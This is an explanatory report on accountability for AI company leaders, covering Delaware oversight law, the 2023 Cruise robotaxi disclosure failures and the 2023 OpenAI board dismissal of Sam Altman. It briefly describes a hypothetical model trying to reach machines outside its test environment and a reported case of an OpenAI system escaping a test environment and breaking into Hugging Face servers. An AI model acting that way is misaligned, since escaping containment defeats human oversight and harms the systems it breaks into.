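# How AI company leaders are held to account for safety and deployment decisions

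## Who can hold an AI company's leader to account, and how

The head of an AI company makes or approves decisions about which models the company trains, how long it tests them and when the public can use them. Accountability means that when one of those decisions does harm, other people can demand an explanation, judge it and penalize whoever made the decision. For AI companies in the United States, this role is divided among boards, owners, employees, customers, regulators, legislators and courts, which have different powers and very different access to the facts.

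### A release decision and the people who can question it

Suppose a company has promised a new model for Thursday. On Monday its testers report that in a few runs the model tried to reach computers outside the test environment. They do not know why, and the test itself may be at fault. Finding out would take about three weeks, and a competitor is close behind. The chief executive releases the model on Thursday. Two months later the model damages a customer's systems, and a journalist learns of the testers' report.

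The chief executive works for the board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, part of the state law that governs many large American companies, a corporation's business is run "by or under the direction of a board", and the bylaws or the board set officers' terms. A board can normally dismiss the chief executive the same day it receives an unsatisfactory report, faster than anyone else can act. But the board mostly knows what the chief executive and staff choose to tell it.

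Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors with or without cause, though they normally need a cause if the company elects its board in staggered classes. A chief executive who also controls the votes can therefore replace the directors before they can dismiss him or her. Under the same law, a holder without a majority also counts as controlling if they have a third of the votes and authority over management, and the two together give them the same power as a majority would.

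Employees and customers have no general right to see the Monday report, but they can leave, and a laboratory whose researchers resign together may suffer more than one that pays a fine. A regulator has whatever powers a statute gives it, which may include demanding records, fining the company or suspending a permit. Legislators can summon the chief executive, ask questions in public and change the law for future cases, but they cannot dismiss anyone at a private company. Courts can compel documents and testimony and award damages, but they are slow and need somebody with a claim to bring the case.

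### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is any person or body that can call the actor to account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but his actor can be an individual or an organisation, so the definition applies fairly easily to company leaders.

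Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible. (From here on, a sanction means any negative consequence that someone imposes for a decision, such as dismissal, a fine, damages, lost customers or a lost licence.) A board that could impose a sanction has therefore held the chief executive to account even if it hears the explanation and accepts it. Explaining a release to an audience that could never have done anything about it does not count. The body that asks the questions also doesn't have to be the one that imposes the sanction. In Bovens's example, ombudsmen expose failures and leave it to parliament to apply the pressure. Similarly, a Senate hearing may have little direct effect on a chief executive, but the evidence it brings out may lead a board or a prosecutor to act.

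Employees and customers fit the definition of an accountability forum awkwardly. Bovens doubted whether interest groups and public panels were full forums, because they often lack the means to judge or sanction. AI researchers, by contrast, can impose a heavy sanction by resigning, but they cannot make anyone explain a decision.

Accountability in this sense differs from moral responsibility, legal liability and transparency, though people often use the word for any of the three. A chief executive may be morally responsible for a reckless release that nobody ever asks about, or may lose the job over a test result that a subordinate hid. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it covers only what a court can find, often against the company rather than a person. A chief executive who has broken no law can still be dismissed within days. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition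 for accountability but not as accountability itself, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. AI companies publish safety policies, for example, which set out the tests and safeguards they require before further training or release. Readers can notice that a company has broken its policy, but they usually cannot require anyone to answer for it.

Having several forums and a large organisation creates two practical difficulties, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes and the problem of many hands. The problem of many eyes is that forums apply different standards, so an investor may praise the Thursday release for the reason a regulator condemns it. The problem of many hands is that several people contributed to the decision. A tester wrote the Monday report, a manager shortened it, a committee discussed the shortened version and the chief executive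 approved the launch. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, hold the person at the top to account for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or work out what each individual did. Bovens thinks the individual approach is morally the most adequate. It also takes the most evidence, and he observes that courts and administrative bodies often pursue the organisation because this spares them the work of identifying individuals.

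### Visible decisions

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the person or body whose decision led to it. It is easiest with a visible decision, one that outsiders can see and date, such as a release, a delay, a withdrawal or a change of published policy. The Thursday launch left an announcement, a version number and an approval record, and the harmed customer can say when the trouble began.

If the chief executive had waited three weeks, outsiders could have seen that too, but not most of the harm the delay caused. If the model would have helped doctors catch some illnesses sooner, the patients who missed out will never know it, and counting them means estimating what would have happened if the launch had gone ahead. Nobody is likely to sue over that. The visible harm from a delay is commercial, in lost sales and a rival's head start, and directors and investors are best placed to notice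 it. A chief executive therefore has reason to fear the board after a delay, and courts and legislators after a release. Which fear is stronger will differ between companies, so accountability does not always encourage caution.

Omissions are even harder to attribute, because a test that nobody ran has no date and often no identifiable person who decided to skip it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company for testing, research or engineering, may leave plenty of records, but outsiders see them only if the company discloses something or the model gets out. Leaders who expect trouble can take advantage of this by delegating a choice or not writing it down, which scholars of government call blame avoidance.

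Disclosure does not settle legal responsibility either. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, found lawyers unsure what charge could apply. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who *knowingly* enter a computer without authorization, and nobody had shown that the company told its agents to do so. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, expected an agent's apparent intentions to be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, thought the argument would depend on what the developers knew and what guardrails they had. If OpenAI had released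 the system, there would still be a question about what it knew, but it would be clear that the company had chosen to expose the public to it.

### The business judgment rule

If shareholders sue in Delaware over the directors' decision to let the Thursday release go ahead, they face the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors without conflicts of interest. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor William Allen (1996) wrote that a judge may find the substance of a decision "stupid", "egregious" or "irrational" and still not hold the directors liable, so long as they used a rational process or were trying in good faith to serve the company. He reasoned that judges and juries are badly equipped to assess business decisions, and that their second-guessing would hurt investors in the long run. He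 also argued that shareholders who wanted better judgement should have elected other directors.

Delaware's statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or from experts the company chose with reasonable care.

A board that reads the Monday report, questions the testers for an hour and still votes for the Thursday release probably has little to fear from its shareholders, even if the launch ends in disaster. The directors run a greater risk if nobody showed them the report. People whom the model injures can bring ordinary injury claims against the company, and the business judgment rule does not protect the company from those claims.

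### The duty of oversight

Caremark was a health-care company whose financial dealings with doctors led to criminal charges and about $250 million in payments. Its shareholders sued the directors in a derivative suit, which shareholders file in the company's name to recover the company's losses. Allen held that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. He set a very high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight." He thought the shareholders' claim was extremely weak and approved a settlement that consisted of compliance promises and required no money from the directors. The shareholders' lawyers were paid $816,000 plus expenses.

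Under Delaware law, a company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, as the law firm Akin explains in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026). Shareholders seeking damages therefore have to show something close to a conscious failure.

In 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a shareholder's complaint against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker with listeria in its plants, was strong enough to proceed. Management had the positive test results, but the board's minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them, according to *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). A lower court had dismissed the case because the company had sanitation manuals, outside audits and regular reports to the board on operations.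 The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes food and that the directors had to try to monitor it themselves. *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019), from the same forum, notes that the shareholder got the evidence through a books-and-records demand, which lets shareholders inspect certain company documents before they sue.

Directors of a frontier AI developer could hardly call dangerous model behaviour a side issue when the company's own safety policy treats it as central. It is less clear what they must do about it. Akin, advising boards whose companies use AI, warns that regulation offers no baseline for directors to be confident they have done enough, and boards whose companies build AI have the same problem. Warnings about AI models can also be harder to interpret than a positive listeria test, which has a settled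 meaning. The testers who wrote the Monday report could not say whether they had found a dangerous model or a broken test, and a defendant would stress that uncertainty. Still, a board with no way of hearing about such results would look much like Blue Bell's.

Both cases were about directors. In January 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, the first explicit ruling to that effect according to Covington's *For the First Time a Delaware Court Holds That Corporate Officers Have* (2023). Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had consciously ignored warnings of widespread sexual harassment. The Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned in part that boards depend on the officers who run the company day to day for timely information (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, 2023). An officer's duty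 mainly covers their own area, with a possible exception for especially egregious warnings elsewhere, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. A chief executive's area is presumably the whole company, so one who read the Monday report and kept it from the board would be a more natural target than the directors.

The new rule did not help the McDonald's shareholders. On March 1 the same judge dismissed their claims against the directors, and dismissed the rest of the suit on demand futility grounds (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). A company's legal claims belong to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring them. To establish demand futility and take over a claim, shareholders must show that the board could not decide impartially. In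 the Blue Bell case, part of the dispute depended on the vote of a retired finance chief who had spent 28 years at the company and whose name was on a college building thanks partly to the controlling family's fundraising. The Supreme Court doubted that he could fairly decide whether to sue a member of that family.

### Who may enforce a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives the public no new way to hold those directors to account. Under these provisions, directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help. A balancing decision satisfies the law if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that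 "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit to its shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. At a private company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so a listing would let many more investors bring this kind of suit. It would still not let the customer harmed by the Thursday release bring one, or a member of the public who thinks the company has abandoned its mission.

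### Indemnification and the Boeing settlement

A leader who loses in court may not have to pay personally, because companies often indemnify their leaders. Indemnification is a company's promise, usually backed by insurance, to cover its leaders' legal costs and many of their liabilities. Under Delaware law, what the company may cover depends on who is suing. If an outsider sues the chief executive over the Thursday release, the company may cover legal fees, judgments, fines and settlements, provided the chief executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the release served the company or at least did not harm it. In a derivative suit, the company may cover only expenses, since otherwise it would be paying itself. In either case, it can advance legal fees if the leader promises to repay them should they turn out not to qualify for indemnification.

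The law firm Skadden (2018) stresses two limits on indemnification. A company can never indemnify bad-faith conduct, and it cannot reimburse directors for what they pay the company to settle a derivative suit. But Delaware also lets a company buy insurance for its leaders against liabilities it could not itself indemnify, and this insurance covers much of what indemnification cannot.

The Boeing 737 MAX litigation is an example of a successful oversight claim. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Public pension funds from New York and Colorado used a books-and-records demand to collect facts, then sued the directors in Boeing's name. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits the demand with making the case possible. In September 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the suit, and that November the directors settled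 for $237.5 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), the insurers of Boeing's directors and executives paid the settlement. The money went to Boeing, less the lawyers' fees and expenses. Neither the company nor the directors admitted wrongdoing, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021).

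Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, calls this the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim ever reached in Delaware's courts. Montgomery (2022), in *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal*, put the cost of the crashes to Boeing at about $22.5 billion, so the insurers returned roughly 1 per cent of the loss, before fees. Boeing also agreed to appoint a new director and create an ombudsperson for engineers who do safety work on behalf of the federal aviation regulator, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. Because insurers paid, the size of a settlement like this is a poor guide to what the people in charge lost. Personal liability may still affect directors, who also dislike depositions and bad publicity, and evidence from banking bears on that more directly.

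Boeing's managers developed the aircraft, its directors allegedly failed to oversee its safety, pension funds brought the case, and insurers paid. Different people can also hold these roles at an AI company, so for each case from 2023 to 2026 we need to establish separately who decided, what they knew at the time, who could impose a sanction, and who bore it.

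## Cruise, 2023: a robotaxi crash that cost the leadership their jobs

Cruise ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. General Motors bought the company in 2016 and owned about 79 per cent of it by 2023, but mostly left Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, to run it. Unlike a chatbot developer, Cruise needed licences for its product. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether its cars could use public roads without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in the city at any time of day (*CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023).

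### The crash and what Cruise's leaders knew

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a downtown junction against the light, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran her over and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car drove about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour, with the woman trapped underneath.

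Most of what outsiders know about the next day comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to find out what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings in a filing to the commission. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators and was not asked to assess the safety of the cars.

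At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues on an internal channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00, where staff discussed the dragging. During the meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six other senior leaders, including Vogt. By 6:28, employees had a link to a 45-second video that showed the whole event. The senior leadership team discussed the dragging at 6:45.

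Shortly after noon, engineers and safety staff showed the leaders a detailed analysis and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it. They thought there was too little data to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". They had some grounds for this, since it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But the fault was in the software, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its driving systems to correct it. The cars continued to carry passengers without the fix until the state intervened three weeks later.

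### What Cruise told reporters and officials

Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct the first news stories, which blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. According to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed, Vogt said nothing would go to the media without his approval, and he wanted to release only the four seconds in which the Nissan hits the woman, to avoid showing her injuries. Staff eventually showed reporters a longer clip that still stopped before the Cruise car dragged her.

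At that point nobody in charge seems to have known about the dragging. After the 6:45 meeting they knew, and they chose not to change the company's statement. Communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged her, and Cruise decided not to answer. Forbes published the claim on 6 October.

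Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions. Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a senior Cruise lawyer described the dragging as the "biggest issue". But the video kept cutting out because the engineer showing it had a bad internet connection, and nobody from Cruise told the regulators what they had missed. An hour later Cruise briefed the DMV. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video there too, again with glitches, but DMV officials recalled footage that ended when the car first stopped. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transit officials, who noticed that the car moved again after stopping and asked about it.

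Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not give it to the DMV until 13 October. NHTSA also required written reports on events before, during and after the crash. Cruise had made a paralegal primarily responsible for these, and the first two omitted the dragging. The third, on 3 November, included it after General Motors pressed Cruise about the omission.

### The suspension and the departures

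On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. California DMV (2023) gave two grounds in its order: the car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose that movement at the meeting on 3 October. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. There was "no set time" for it to end, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

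Vogt had phoned the DMV's director that morning to ask for an alternative to the order. He later described the call as a "Hail Mary". The order also automatically suspended Cruise's authority from the commission to carry passengers without a driver. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations in all its cities.

Vogt resigned in November, in the same week that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. On 14 December much of the remaining senior leadership left, and Cruise announced that it would cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* reports that the company fired nine executives over the crash. CBT News reported that both co-founders and nine other leaders had resigned or lost their jobs.

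### Quinn Emanuel's verdict, and the prosecutors'

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. There was "no captain of the ship". Different people attended different briefings, and some of them learned about the dragging only when they watched the video with the officials. The chief legal officer told the firm that he had attended the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. After the suspension, Vogt, the chief executive, wrote to colleagues that somebody must have made "a bad judgement call" and that he wanted to know how it had happened. This is the problem of many hands, but Vogt ran the organisation and had known about the subject of the meeting since that morning.

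The firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It reasoned that Cruise was unlikely to hide the video from one agency on the same day it sent it to another. It found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging, but it did not think their relief proved an earlier plan to mislead the agency. This reasoning is fair, but Cruise was paying the firm, as Welch (2024) pointed out in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, and the company wanted its cars back on the road.

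Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel had concentrated on the briefings, so the two accounts overlap only partly. They are still hard to reconcile on intent. A company may admit more than it believes to avoid a trial, and a law firm may be slow to find bad faith in a client. Neither account establishes that Vogt himself meant to deceive a regulator.

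### The fines and the lost permit

The California Public Utilities Commission was the first to pursue a fine. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), it accused Cruise of withholding a full account of the crash for 15 days and then misleading the public about how open it had been. The commission did not have to prove intent, because leaving out an essential fact can break its rules. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A commission judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise agreed to that amount. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024, as Chiem (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*.

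Claims Journal (2024) called this the maximum penalty, which is true only under the statute that the commission used. The commission had also cited a law allowing fines of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted as a separate offence. Fifteen days at that rate would come to $1.5 million, the possible fine that Fortune (2024) had reported. Under another cited statute, an officer, director or employee of a passenger carrier who breaks the commission's rules commits a misdemeanour and can face a fine of up to $5,000, three months in jail or both. The commission directed its order only at the company.

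In 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports and put the company under closer supervision for at least two years. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets set conditions.

The three penalties, all imposed on the company, total $2,112,500. ABC7 News reported that Cruise also settled with the injured woman. The DMV did not fine Cruise, but its suspension almost certainly cost the company far more. Cruise lost its driverless taxi business in its home city less than eleven weeks after winning the right to charge for rides around the clock, and it still had to pay for its engineers and cars. When the commission approved its fine the following June, Cruise's passenger permit was still suspended, with no date for its return, NBC Bay Area reported.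 The cost of losing the permit alone is hard to estimate because Cruise was already spending heavily before the crash. For scale, EVMagz reported that General Motors planned to put $850 million into Cruise as it resumed testing, which is about 400 times the combined fines.

Neither the regulators nor the prosecutors could dismiss a Cruise executive, but they gave the company's owner strong reasons to do so. A company can pay a $2 million fine and keep the same managers, but to recover a suspended permit it has to satisfy the regulator. The DMV required Cruise to explain, among other things, why it had not shared the complete footage at the start, which would have been awkward for the people who had made that mistake. Prosecutors also counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees responsible for the false report had left.

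### What the executives lost their jobs for

The evidence suggests that the departures were mainly due to Cruise's disclosures about the accident. Quinn Emanuel's report indicates that Cruise removed senior leaders from its legal, regulatory and communications teams because they had been involved in those disclosures. By January, eleven employees with a direct or indirect part in the briefings had left. All three fines were also for what Cruise told the authorities or left out.

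It is harder to tell how much of the suspension was due to the safety of the cars and how much to Cruise's disclosure. Either ground might have been enough for the DMV, and a regulator who had heard everything on 3 October could still have decided that the cars were unsafe. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but its review covered only disclosure, which may have led it to give the software too little weight. However, DMV officials had the full video for eleven days before they acted, and at a meeting midway through that period they were angry mainly because they felt Cruise had misled them.

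Vogt and West's decision after lunch on 3 October to keep the fleet running was the one that affected safety most directly. No authority fined anyone for it, and Quinn Emanuel did not assess whether it was right. If other executives draw a lesson from Cruise, it may well be to tell regulators everything quickly. That is a good lesson, but a company can follow it and still put an unsafe product on the road.

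### Why it took only weeks

The suspension came 22 days after the crash, and most of the senior leadership had gone within 11 weeks. Boeing's shareholders, by comparison, waited years for a settlement, which insurers paid. Several features of the Cruise case made it easier to act.

The crash badly injured one woman at a known place and time, so nobody had to estimate statistically whether the car had harmed her. The car's cameras recorded it. Cruise controlled the recording at first, which is partly why it could give such an incomplete account, but it could not change what the video showed once officials had a copy. Having several regulators also helped, because the DMV learned about the car's second movement from another government agency. Bovens, by contrast, treats many forums with different standards as a difficulty for the person answering to them.

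The DMV could also act before anyone had settled who was to blame. It needed to find an unreasonable risk to the public, which is much easier to show than bad faith by a director, and it could stop the cars that day. General Motors held most of Cruise's shares, so it could replace the people running its subsidiary without persuading scattered investors or waiting for a lawsuit.

### Vogt's resignation and the end of the venture

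Vogt's resignation as chief executive probably amounted to a sanction, though the evidence is circumstantial. He left within a month of the suspension, while Cruise's cars were off the road and its majority owner, General Motors, was investigating. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later listed the chief executive among leaders who were disengaged or had failed to grasp what the public was owed. Whether anyone forced him out is less clear than in the other cases, because the later dismissals followed the firm's advice to the boards of Cruise and General Motors to evaluate the senior leadership, and Vogt had left before most of them took effect.

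Cruise might also have failed without the crash. Robotaxis were expensive to develop, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so it is risky to blame the end of the venture on what happened on 3 October. Cost is a much weaker explanation for the departures, which came a year earlier. On the morning after the crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet. After the old leadership had gone, Cruise restarted testing in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. If General Motors had already given up on robotaxis in late 2023, it would have had little reason to find new managers for the business.

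## OpenAI, 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and takes him back

In the week that Kyle Vogt left Cruise, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do so without help from a lawsuit or regulator. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

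### A nonprofit board with a commercial company beneath it

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, and they created one in 2019. Microsoft invested $13 billion in it between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Business school professors Wade and Bach (2023) put Microsoft's share at 49 per cent and noted that OpenAI capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

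The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including its for-profit arm. Its independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Since a nonprofit has no owners, Microsoft could not replace the directors the way General Motors could replace the people running Cruise. Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later described the organisation in testimony as "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. Investors and many employees, however, held stakes in the for-profit arm and stood to lose a lot of money if the board damaged it.

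In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors had four of the six votes, just enough for a majority.

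### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to remain president. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of the director of research.

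Murati then tried to get Altman and Brockman reinstated. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the board replaced her on 19 November with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI research group. More than 700 OpenAI employees, the great majority of the staff, signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, also signed it.

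The board gave in on 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, at first, their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation, as the journalist Ronan Farrow recounted in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

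Altman lost his job for four days and his board seat for sixteen weeks, while the directors who had tried to hold him to account faced a heavier penalty.

### What the directors objected to

The directors gave much fuller explanations in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been considering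 these concerns for about a year.

McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said that other people at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. As one example, she testified that after Toner published a paper implying some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed from the board. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley considered this so serious because the nonprofit board's main task was to oversee the for-profit company, and that oversight depended on what Altman told the board.

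The witnesses also discussed particular releases, though mostly to make the same complaint about candour. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, quoted her as saying she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

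Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, which is reason for some caution about her evidence, but her account agrees with Toner's. They objected that the board, which had the most power over Altman, had learned of his biggest decision at the same time as the public. Neither is on record as saying that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release or that the board would have stopped it.

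Murati's evidence bears more directly on safety. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she testified Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from this review. Musk's lawyer put a similar allegation, about GPT-4 Turbo, to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Schizer replied that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering a hypothetical question, but he was surely right that the outcome doesn't excuse the conduct, because directors who can't believe what they are told about safety reviews have no basis for judging releases.

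Altman rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". No court has decided which account is true.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings.

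WilmerHale concluded that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. It found that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances, or by anything OpenAI had told investors, customers or business partners. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale was more critical of the process, in which the directors had hurried and had not given important stakeholders notice, completed an inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI.

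The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board and elected three more directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is narrow. Hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and a board that has lost confidence in one does not need to show that it had no choice. More importantly, OpenAI's summary leaves open whether Altman had misled the directors. WilmerHale confirmed that they had described their reasons honestly, which does not establish that those reasons were correct.

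The finding about safety also depends on how one classifies the complaints. It fits Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, which was that nobody had informed the board. It is harder to reconcile with Murati's account of the safety review. If an executive makes a false statement about a safety procedure, a lawyer can reasonably classify it as a matter of trust, but it also concerns safety.

OpenAI never published a full report. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, but Farrow says that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings and that the public got a press release of about 800 words. Quinn Emanuel's published findings on Cruise let outsiders check which executives knew about the dragging and at what hour, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its board's complaints in the same way. If Farrow is right, there is also no written report for a court or a regulator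 to demand later, so oral briefings are useful for avoiding blame, whatever OpenAI's reasons for choosing them.

Farrow and his colleague Andrew Marantz filled part of the gap in April 2026 with a long investigation for the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that it drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the two reporters said they had spoken to more than a hundred people and found no "smoking gun", only a long accumulation of smaller incidents. These ranged from trivial ones, such as a boast about table tennis, to an allegation that Altman had deceived directors and executives about the safety tests a product required. The reporters also spoke to many people who defended him, and Farrow said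 Altman had acknowledged some problems and attributed them partly to wanting to please people.

### The Musk trial

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a commercial company and had unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts, break up the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. These remedies would also have helped Musk, who owns a competing AI company, xAI.

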